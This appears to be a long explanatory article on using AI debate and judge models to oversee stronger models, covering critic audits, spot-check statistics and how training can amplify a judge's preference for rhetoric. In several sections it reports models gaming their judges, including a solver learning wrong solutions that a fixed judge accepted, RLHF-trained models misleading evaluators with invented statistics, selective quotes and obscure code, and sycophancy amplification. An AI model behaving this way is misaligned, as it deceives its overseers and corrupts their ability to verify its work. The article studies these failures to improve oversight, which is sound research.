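The gain depended on how weak the judge was. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge reduced it to 7.3, and both changes together left 1.9 points, too few to rule out chance. Debate scores hardly changed in any of these tests. The gain shrank because the judge had become better at assessing solutions without a critic. Developers with access to a better judge model may therefore get much of the benefit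 by using it, but they won't have one when the debaters are already the strongest models in existence.

### A critic worth checking

One of the programming problems is to build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program reported the task as impossible if s was less than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root, so the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. For three nodes the minimum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program would wrongly try to build a tree for s = 3.

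Without the critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. With the critic, it read the argument about the minimum, rederived the bound and traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3. It then rejected the program, which passed only four of the ten hidden tests. The critic had narrowed the problem to a claim that took a few lines to test, so the judge didn't have to solve all of it.

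Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of repeating it. In the table, "judge alone" is the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the solution. The critics' scores are calculated from the study's error counts. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

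| Debaters and judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 82% | 31% |

Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. The experiment therefore can't show which condition matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

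In one debate with the gpt-oss models, the proposer's program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge didn't check the objection against the program. It drew up a table of tests in which the program had a special rule for n = 0, though no such rule existed, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. Because the judge was so confident, uncertainty sampling would never have sent this debate to an expert.

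Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than the checking rates suggest. With a critic, their macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers suspect "rubber stamping". If they are right, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's opinion as the label, which might work until training rewarded the critic for misleading answers.

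An earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako (February 2026) found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse plausible arguments, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency.

### One critique is enough at test time

In the three successful pairings, the judge needed only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Adding the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Across 976 programming debates, the rebuttals changed 36 of the Qwen3.5-35B judge's verdicts and raised its error rate by 0.8 points. A full debate cost $0.059 per problem, compared with $0.021 for one with only the critic's opening statement.

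If the same were true of expert judges, dropping the rebuttals would reduce t, the hours per verdict. Halving the reading and thinking time would cut the price of a verdict from $25 to $12.50. But the judges in this study could see the whole problem and test claims themselves. The human judges in New York saw only quotes, and some of their errors came from stopping too early. Rebuttals may also be more useful during training, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test this. In Google DeepMind's mathematics run, a rebuttal by the solver compensated for a weakened judge.

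### An audit before the run

Since debate helped only some judges, Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before using it on a new kind of task:

1. Obtain reliable labels for a small sample of solutions.
2. Compare the critic's opinions and the judge's unaided verdicts with those labels. If the critic isn't clearly better, debate is unlikely to help.
3. Run short debates on the sample and read them to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

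This uses expert verdicts economically, because researchers can use a single label to score the critic, the judge alone and the judge with a critic. They can also reuse it to score any number of other judge models and prompts, paying only for computing.

The sample still can't be very small. With 120 logic puzzles, the interval for the Gemini pairing ran from 6.1 to 22.7 points. A sample of that size would cost $3,000 at $25 per label and can reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more. Detecting a five-point gain would take about 680 labels, or $17,000. An expert may also need more than 15 minutes to decide whether a solution is right without help from a debate.

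Reading the debates takes further work. In the study, Claude Opus classified how the judges reasoned, and no one has yet compared its classifications with a person's. The large contrasts, such as the fall from 82% to 31%, probably don't depend on fine distinctions, but a developer who used a model for step 3 would want an expert to review some of its classifications.

Wrong labels can make an audit unreliable, because sound verdicts get counted as mistakes. In BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks, most often ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required one day fewer. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Experts who label medical or legal questions can make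 the same kind of error if a question can be read two ways.

### What a sample without errors proves

Once a run is under way, spot-checks can put a limit on how often the judge model is wrong. If its error rate is e, the probability that n random checks find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

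e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random checks, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Cost at $25 per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $750 |
| 100 | 3% | $2,500 |
| 300 | 1% | $7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $75,000 |

The cost of spot-checking depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on the number of debates in the run. Three hundred checks that find no errors give the same upper limit on the error rate for 50,000 debates as for a million.

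While repairing BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues compared five of their automated reviewer's judgements with those of a stronger model. All five agreed, but Elasky and colleagues noted that with such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 56.6%.

A sample with no errors is also unlikely for most current judge models. In the five pairings, the judges were wrong in 8% to 22% of debates. A judge that is wrong 12% of the time has only about a 2% chance of passing 30 checks without an error. The formula is more useful for a narrower group of verdicts that a developer hopes to leave unchecked, such as those the judge gives with at least 95% confidence. Finding one error in 100 checks, rather than none, raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

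### Correcting the judge's average

Developers also want to know how good the debaters' answers are on average. The judge model can give millions of verdicts, but its average may be biased. Experts' verdicts are a better standard, but a small sample of them gives an imprecise average. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a way to combine the two sets of verdicts without assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues work out how precise this method is for judge models.

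Let a verdict be 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The judge model decides N debates that nobody checks, and experts check another n, chosen at random, that the judge has also decided. The estimated share of answers that experts would accept is

estimate = (1/N) × ΣJ + (1/n) × Σ(E − J)

J is the judge's verdict and E is the expert's. The first sum covers the unchecked debates and the second covers the checked ones. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the unchecked answers. In 400 checks, experts overrule it 40 times, rejecting 32 answers it had accepted and accepting 8 it had rejected. The average correction is (8 − 32) / 400, or −6 points, so the estimate is 64%. Its margin of error is about three points, compared with nearly five for an estimate from the 400 expert verdicts alone.

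The method needs fewer expert verdicts because corrections usually vary less than the verdicts themselves. If experts accept half of all answers, their verdicts have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the judge agrees with them 90% of the time and its errors are balanced. The correction E − J is then +1 in 5% of cases, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0 and its variance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The number of expert verdicts needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so it falls by a factor of 2.5.

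A developer who used experts alone would need about 384 verdicts, costing $9,600, to estimate the share within five percentage points. Using the judge model's verdicts as well reduces the number of expert verdicts needed. The table is based on the assumptions that experts accept half of all answers, the judge's errors are balanced and its verdicts are plentiful.

| Judge agrees with experts | Expert verdicts needed | Cost | Expert verdicts needed, tuned version |
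|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 307 | $7,675 | 246 |
| 90% | 154 | $3,850 | 138 |
| 95% | 77 | $1,925 | 73 |

The tuned version comes from *PPI++* (2023) and addresses cases where the basic method does worse than expert verdicts alone. If experts accept 90% of answers, their verdicts have a variance of 0.09. A judge that agrees with them 90% of the time, with balanced errors, produces corrections with a variance of 0.10, so using it makes the estimate slightly worse. *PPI++* multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ chosen from the data, where λ = 0 uses only experts and λ = 1 is the basic method. In this example the best λ is about 0.44, which reduces the number of expert verdicts needed by a fifth.

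An older approach from medical testing separately estimates how often the judge recognises right and wrong answers, then uses those rates to correct the judge's average verdict. Chen and colleagues prove that this approach is less precise. With 90% agreement, it would need about 216 expert verdicts instead of 154.

The results of Elasky and colleagues imply that, if the answer key stands in for the expert, the Qwen3.5-35B judge would reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by about 7% with consultancy and about 39% with debate. The reduction with consultancy is small because the judge was wrong in nearly a fifth of cases and the corrections varied almost as much as the expert verdicts themselves. The reduction with debate is larger because debate made the judge more accurate, which makes each expert check more informative.

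In fields without an answer key, expert judgments may change AI verdicts a great deal. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026), economists who had written 44 meta-analyses ranked AI-written reports on their own papers by usefulness. Those who remembered the journal's original referee report usually ranked it first, and never last. Three AI judges almost always ranked the referee report last. Collecting more verdicts from the same AI judges would have measured their preference more precisely without bringing it closer to the economists' preference.

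The method needs expert labels that the judge model was not trained on, since the model will look too accurate on its own training examples. A developer with few labels would have to hold some of them back from training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids much of this loss by training several models, each on a different part of the labels, and correcting each one with the labels left out of its training. Its estimates are more precise than those from a single split.

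Another problem arises if experts check single steps while the judge model decides whole debates. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem in search, where people label individual documents but the score is for the whole list of results. No one appears to have adapted its method to debate.

### Random checks and targeted checks

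Random checks can estimate an average well, but they often miss rare tricks. Suppose debaters have discovered an argument that always fools the judge, and it appears in 100 of 50,000 debates. Three hundred random checks, costing $7,500, have only a 45% chance of including at least one of those 100 debates.

Targeted checks cover debates that look suspicious, for example because one debater's style has changed abruptly or because the judge repeated a claim without testing it. Suppose a filter flags 500 debates that contain 80 of the 100 tricks. Checking 20 of them would cost $500 and have a 97% chance of finding at least one trick. Sampling sub-claims inside a debate works similarly, but its aim is to catch a lie in one argument, not to find a weakness in the judge.

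A developer who sent experts only the cases where the two debaters disagreed would have missed most of the critics' mistakes in Elasky and colleagues' study. The Qwen3.5-122B critic agreed with a wrong solution in 67% of its mistakes, and the Opus 4.6 critic did so in 92%.

Targeted checks also distort the error rate. If 16% of flagged debates contain an error, this says very little about the other 49,500. Statisticians correct for this by giving each checked item a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection:

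error rate = (1/N) × Σ(error / probability of selection)

Here N is the number of debates in the run, the sum covers the checked debates, and "error" is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Suppose experts check 250 of the 500 flagged debates and 250 of the other 49,500. A flagged debate had a 1 in 2 chance of being checked and any other debate had a 1 in 198 chance, so the checked debates get weights of 2 and 198 respectively. If experts find 40 errors in the flagged group and 10 in the rest, the estimated total is 40 × 2 + 10 × 198 = 2,060 errors, or 4.1% of the run. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10%.

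Prediction-powered inference assumes random selection in its basic form, but the same weights can be applied to its corrections. Weighting works only if every debate has some chance of selection. If the developer never checks debates that the filter marks as safe, no calculation can recover the errors among them. The estimate above depends mainly on the ten errors outside the flagged group, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 2% to 6.5%. A sensible plan would reserve part of the expert budget for random checks and set the minimum number of these checks by how precise the error rate has to be.

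### New debaters need new checks

A fixed judge model's error rate can change during training because the solutions it judges change. In Google DeepMind's mathematics run, without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the fixed judge accepted, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. An audit before training would have measured the judge's error rate on solutions that soon stopped being typical.

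Kenton and colleagues point out that, without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Repeated spot-checks could show this. To detect a fall in the judge's accuracy from 90% to 80%, a developer would need about 196 random checks before the fall and as many after it. Twenty rounds of 196 checks would take 3,920 expert verdicts and cost $98,000, about 8% of the price of having experts judge all 50,000 debates. With that many comparisons, about one false alarm is likely at the usual 5% threshold, so a developer who gets a poor result should check a second sample before halting the run.

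Fewer rounds of checks would cost less but would give the debaters more time to exploit a weakness before the next check. The developer could also check early if the debaters' reward rises unexpectedly. The rise may come from better answers or from a newly discovered trick, and the developer can find out which by having experts judge a sample of recent debates.

Discovering a bias doesn't remove it from training. In the example with 90% agreement and balanced errors, the average correction is zero, yet one verdict in ten is wrong, which means 5,000 wrong winners in a run of 50,000 debates. If the judge is too generous by six points on average, subtracting six points from every reward won't help either, because debaters learn from the differences between rewards, which stay the same.

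*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples in a judge model's prompt while keeping the answers being judged fixed. When most of the examples were accepted answers, the judge accepted far too many, which raised measured accuracy on one test by 26.8 points. Balancing the examples removed this inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. The study recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on every new kind of material.

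To improve the rewards, a developer needs to know which debates the judge gets wrong. The developer could estimate a separate correction for each type of argument, but every type needs its own sample. At 154 checks each, ten types would require 1,540 expert verdicts and cost $38,500. The developer could instead retrain the judge on the errors that experts have found, or change the rules to block the trick that fooled it, as Google DeepMind did when it limited the length of critiques. Either change alters what the debaters learn next, so the earlier estimate of the judge's error rate no longer applies and the developer has to pay for a new random sample.

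## How a judge model can amplify a preference for rhetoric

Spot-checks measure how often a judge model is wrong, but consistent mistakes do more harm in training than random ones. A likely source of consistent mistakes is rhetorical bias, a judge's tendency to favour confident, fluent, long or well-presented arguments whether or not they are true. Experts probably have some of it too, and in a single verdict it may hardly matter. Training can make it matter in four steps:

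1. Experts usually pick the sounder argument, but slightly favour good presentation when two arguments are about equally sound.
2. A judge model learns from a modest number of their verdicts. Presentation varies in every debate, while a particular fact about kidney disease may decide only one or two, so presentation is the easier cue to learn.
3. The debaters argue before the judge model many thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever wins.
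4. Once the debaters have found most of the good evidence, polishing their speeches is the cheapest way to win more often, and style becomes a main source of reward.

### A simple model of selection

Suppose a judge scores each argument as

score = truth + b × style

Truth and style are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, so both average zero and mostly lie between −2 and 2. The judge's rhetorical bias is b. With b = 0.5, a point of style counts half as much as a point of truth.

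The simplest way to optimise against this judge is best-of-N sampling, which means writing N arguments and keeping the one with the highest score. On average, the chosen argument has

truth = m / √(1 + b²) and style = b × m / √(1 + b²)

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from the standard normal distribution. For N = 16, m is about 1.77.

| Bias b | Truth of the chosen argument | Style of the chosen argument |
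|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

A bias of 0.5 looks fairly harmless here. It makes the gain in truth 11% smaller than it could be. Selecting from 1,000 candidates instead of 16 still raises truth, to 2.90, and raises style to 1.45.

A judge model can amplify a preference for rhetoric when truth is harder to improve than style. A story or a patient's file contains only so much relevant evidence, and a well-trained debater may already use most of it. Suppose its candidate arguments vary only a fifth as much in truth as they did at the start of training, but vary as much in style as before. Style then accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 20%, although b is still 0.5.

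### When style costs truth

In a speech of 150 words, 50 words of confident framing leave less room for evidence. Let r be the strength of this trade-off, so that truth and style have a correlation of −r, and let d be the spread (standard deviation) of truth among the candidates. Selection lowers truth if

b × r > d

With b = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the left side is 0.25. At the start d is 1, and choosing the highest-scoring arguments improves truth. But if d falls below 0.25 as the debaters use up the available evidence, each further round of selection makes the arguments less true while their scores keep rising. This is over-optimisation, in which a learned reward keeps increasing after the quality it is supposed to measure has peaked. Google DeepMind's mathematics run followed this pattern when it had no critic.

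Buying more expert verdicts makes a judge model's preference for rhetoric, b, closer to the experts' own but doesn't remove it. A model trained on few verdicts may have a b of 0.8 when the experts' b is 0.5. Ten times as many verdicts would reduce the random part of that error by a factor of about three, but the model's b would still approach 0.5 rather than zero as verdicts were added.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Even with unlimited data, a reward model reproduces any average bias in people's choices. If people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, agreeing answers score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. If all answers of the same kind get the same score, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41β),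 where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. A model that agreed half of the time before training would agree 88% of the time at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

### How an opponent can cancel style

In debate, the verdict depends on the difference between two scores:

lead = (difference in truth) + b × (difference in style)

If both debaters are copies of one model, training should make them about equally good at rhetoric, so most of its effect on the judge should cancel out. A consultant has no opponent to offset the effect of its rhetoric.

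Suppose an honest argument has a truth of 1 and a dishonest one a truth of 0, with b = 0.5 and style varying as before. A judge who accepts any consultant scoring above 0.5 is right 84% of the time. If training raises every consultant's style by two points, the judge accepts almost everything, and accuracy drops to 58%. The judge could restore its accuracy by raising the threshold to 1.5, but would have to know how much style had increased. A judge of debates is right 92% of the time, both before and after the two sides each gain two points of style.

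Even when the debaters' styles cancel out and the verdicts stay accurate, training still rewards style, because each debater wins more often by being more stylish than its opponent. Neither debater has a reason to object to padding if the judge likes it. With a fixed word limit, both may also drop evidence to make room for padding. If that halves the honest debater's lead in truth, the judge's accuracy falls from 92% to 76%.

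The effects of style also don't cancel out when the dishonest debater gains more from it. An honest debater may have to say that the evidence is mixed, while a dishonest one can sound certain and invent a neater story. If this gives the dishonest debater one extra point of style, accuracy is again 76%, and with two extra points the judge does no better than chance. An opponent also does little to help a judge who repeats claims without checking them.

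### The threshold between strong and weak judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have come up with and correct a bias once a debater points it out. But a judge who accepts flattering or misleading evidence will train debaters to supply it. If this is right, debate improves a judge's verdicts only if the judge's ability is above some threshold.

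The simple model has such a threshold. Suppose the honest side leads by one point of truth, the dishonest side leads by one point of style, and training makes both leads four times as large. The accuracy of a judge with b = 0.5 then rises from 76% to 99.8%, while that of a judge with b = 1.5, facing the same debaters, falls from 41% to 17%. The threshold is b = 1, where the two leads carry equal weight.

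Irving and Askell stress that the threshold is only an intuition. The region between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Shapira and colleagues found evidence of variation between questions, although not in debates. For each of many factual questions, they gave public reward models 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions as N grew, but reduced it on the others.

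A developer who looks only at average accuracy could therefore miss a serious problem. A judge model might make debaters more truthful on two thirds of questions and less truthful on the rest while still improving overall accuracy.

### More persuasive debaters and consultants

The main test of amplification in debate is Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. As in the New York debates, the questions came from QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, and software verified the quotes. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per round and the consultant up to 300, so the judge read about the same amount in both.

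To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument (16 in the main comparisons), and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism. The researchers did not tell GPT-4-Turbo which answer was correct, so any gain in accuracy had to come from optimising for persuasion.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among twenty debaters built from four models and calculated their Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. On a separate set of questions, the researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants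 made the judge less accurate, because optimisation helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers trained 30 people from an annotation platform and kept 21 as judges, based on the quality of their explanations and their agreement with each other. This selection did not require an answer key. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test. The whole project collected 6,476 verdicts in over a thousand hours of work, or at least nine minutes per verdict, somewhat less than the 15 minutes assumed in the hypothetical training run.

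The human results show that debate beats consultancy, but they provide less evidence on whether persuasive debaters help people. The only direct evidence comes from a smaller experiment with 519 verdicts, which used two less persuasive models as debaters. Judges were less accurate with these models than with GPT-4-Turbo, but their accuracy was very similar for the two models despite a wide gap in Elo ratings. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and models. Ratings from a judge model may therefore be a poor predictor of what will persuade an expert.

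### Why rhetoric did not win

If the debaters had mainly learned to exploit the weaknesses of the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, its verdicts should have been less accurate when the same model also chose the arguments than when another model did. Instead, they were less accurate when GPT-4-Base chose the arguments. GPT-4-Base's strong tendency to prefer whichever answer came first confounds this comparison, but the result gives no sign that exploitation outweighed better evidence.

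The rules also limited the effect of style. In early trials, GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments even when shorter ones were more truthful, so the researchers set strict word limits and discarded arguments outside them. They also judged every debate twice, with the order of the answers reversed, because judge models often preferred one position. The good results come from debates in which length and position could have little effect on the verdict.

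Verified quotes helped the judge more than the debaters' arguments did. When debaters could write arguments but not quote, dishonest debaters could lie more easily and accuracy fell. Accuracy was much higher when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue. The debaters' own words therefore helped the dishonest side on balance, at least with a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Of the human judges who completed a survey, 81% also said they relied mainly on the quotes.

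The experiment is a mild test of amplification for two reasons. Picking the best of 16 arguments is weak optimisation compared with thousands of training updates, and the underlying models had already learned to be honest, so they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. A debater trained to win would stop conceding, and its dishonest arguments might improve more than its honest ones. Arnesen and colleagues' training run is somewhat reassuring because it also improved verdicts with debate but not with consultancy, but its four-point gain is too small to rule out longer training going wrong.

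The remaining human errors seem to come more from weak advocacy than from clever rhetoric. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases the honest debater used poor evidence, often missing a quote that would have settled the question, and in 25% the judge overlooked something. Combining up to six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling would have helped much less if all the judges had fallen for the same tricks.

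### Models that convinced evaluators of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looks for amplification outside debate, in ordinary training from human feedback. It distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is correctness, which only experts without a time limit can reliably assess. The human reward is the approval of people with limited time. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for those people. A model that exploits the substitute may also learn to fool the people the substitute imitates.

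They trained small language models on QuALITY questions and on programming problems. For QuALITY, they trained one reward model on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and another on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly tried simple tests.

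Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people from the freelance platform Upwork were given the full story to read and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. The table shows how often evaluators made a mistake, and how often they accepted an output on tasks the model got wrong both before and after training.

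| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from Khan and colleagues' verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, but the models were hardly more correct. On QuALITY, the models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotes, and contradicted themselves less often. On programming problems, they wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote. Approval rose even though evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and tested them more thoroughly.

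A re-examination of the code casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the QuALITY stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models had not seen the stories. Khan and colleagues' human judges hadn't read them either, but they had more information than a single argument. A reward model that sees only the argument can learn what sounds convincing but has little chance of learning what is true.

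When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with complete stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little but did not become less accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the other QuALITY reward. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off, and nobody has rerun it.

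In the simple model, Wen and colleagues had set d close to zero on QuALITY. Their models could not make their answers more truthful, so training could reward only style. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when the judge model lacks material that the human judges used, but poor evidence that ordinary training misleads people. A developer who trains a judge model on expert verdicts in medical debates should give it every scan, quote and calculation that the experts saw.

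### A hundred pairs are enough to teach a preference

A judge model can learn a stylistic preference from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 pairs of answers and removed those that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs that were identical except for the formatting, always labelling the formatted answer as better. They tested the resulting reward models on other pairs that differed only in format, so an unbiased model would choose the formatted answer 50% of the time.

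| Formatted pairs added | Share of training data | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

One expert can give a hundred verdicts in about 25 hours. If that expert consistently prefers numbered lists, those verdicts could in principle make a model favour lists too, even if it was also trained on tens of thousands of other verdicts. The experiment exaggerates this danger because its pairs differed only in format, while a real expert's preference for a format would be mixed with judgements about content.

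Training a language model against a biased reward model then made its answers biased too. The effect was strongest in online training, where the reward model scores new answers as the language model learns to write them. Debate training works this way by design. After 20,000 pairs, online training had produced about as much bias as ordinary training did with 60,000, and the bias kept growing.

Existing judge models have strong stylistic preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with an affirmative, confident tone 88.75% of the time. Six of the seven models tested favoured bold text, so a panel of them would share that bias. They disagreed about tone, and one model chose the affirmative version only 21% of the time. People in Chatbot Arena showed some of the same preferences, but more weakly. The answers they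 chose were 20% longer on average than the ones they rejected, compared with 36% for GPT-4's choices on another test. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it is consistent with the concern that a judge model can have a larger b than the people it replaces.

More recent reward models have not solved the problem. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared pairs of answers with and without the term "AI". An ordinary reward model scored the version with the term higher 76.9% of the time. Three designs meant to be more robust also favoured it, one of them 96.8% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which training on an ordinary reward model's labels produced longer answers with more bold text and paragraph breaks.

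### The missing test with experts

None of these measurements comes from doctors, lawyers or scientists judging work in their own fields. Wen and colleagues' student programmers come closest. Nine of the ten made more errors after the model's training, but they had ten minutes and some had little experience with competitive programming. Wen and colleagues list the effect of evaluators' skill as an open question.

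Experts may have a smaller b than lay judges because they recognise content that others can only judge by how it is presented. Their b could be negative for some traits. The physicians who worked on *ClinAlign*, for example, wanted answers without digressions. Experts may instead respond to different cues, such as correct jargon and the conventions of a journal article. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may also be biased towards answers that match their own beliefs, and a specialist has more beliefs about the subject than a lay judge does. The researchers conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who asked a question also judges the answers. Developers could have one expert ask the question and another judge the answers.

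Measuring an expert panel's bias toward polished arguments would be cheap. Distinguishing a 60% preference from no preference takes about 194 pairs that differ only in style, which would cost $4,850 at $25 a verdict. The judge model can judge the same pairs for almost nothing. If experts choose the polished version 55% of the time and the model chooses it 80% of the time, most of the bias comes from the model. Experts may notice that the pairs are artificial, so a better test would mix in pairs where the plainer argument is slightly stronger.

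### Verdicts on single claims

The most direct way to remove the influence of style is to have an expert judge one disputed claim, such as whether a drug is safe at a given dose, without seeing the speeches. Like the short checks in debate theory, this would save most of the expert's reading time, and Khan and colleagues' experiment with quotes alone suggests it could also make verdicts more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset whose GPT-4 judge rated qualities such as truthfulness separately instead of giving a general preference.

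Having an expert check individual claims doesn't work against selective evidence. Wen and colleagues' models sometimes supported wrong answers with genuine quotes from the story, and an expert who checked each quote would have approved them all. Someone still has to decide whether the true claims support the conclusion, which is often the hard part in medicine and law. Irving and Askell suggest a less drastic option: restricting debaters to styles that people judge well. They note that calm, factual statements might be best, but that the opposite is also possible.

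Paying experts to write out their reasoning may be less useful than it sounds. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the New York debates. It became a better judge when it learned to predict the correct answers, but a worse one when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

### Paired examples that differ only in style

Developers can also teach the judge model that a style cue is uninformative. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to do this with existing verdicts. The method starts with pairs in which neither answer has a given trait, such as jargon, vagueness or a list format. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to add the trait, but the pair keeps its original verdict. After enough such pairs, the trait no longer predicts which answer wins.

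In debate, the rewritten text would be the losing speech. A developer who has paid $40,000 for 1,600 expert verdicts could produce several new pairs from many of them without collecting more verdicts. An expert should still check a sample, because adding vagueness or jargon can change what a speech claims. Too many of these pairs could teach the judge model to penalise lists even when they make an argument easier to follow.

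Even this may be unnecessary for traits that a program can count. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to score quality and format separately, and to keep the quality score unrelated to the amount of formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other tests. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and produced a worse model. Paired examples are more useful for confidence and false balance, which a program can't count.

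But a judge that passes a paired test may still be unsafe to optimise against. *Alignment Tampering* reports that four reward models with no bias towards the term "AI" in paired comparisons still gave higher average scores to answers containing it during best-of-N sampling. The term presumably appeared alongside other features that raised the scores, and paired examples can correct a bias towards such features only if someone has thought of them.

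### Fresh verdicts on the newest arguments

Debaters will find cues that nobody thought of, and experts can only judge those once they appear. A variation on Shapira and colleagues' mathematics shows why early verdicts aren't enough. Suppose experts prefer a polished but wrong argument 60% of the time for nine out of ten kinds of polish, and reject the tenth kind 99% of the time. The average tilt in the reward is

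0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

With very light training, debaters would become less polished, and a developer might conclude that the verdicts had solved the problem. With stronger training, the debaters would drop the tenth kind and use more of the other nine.

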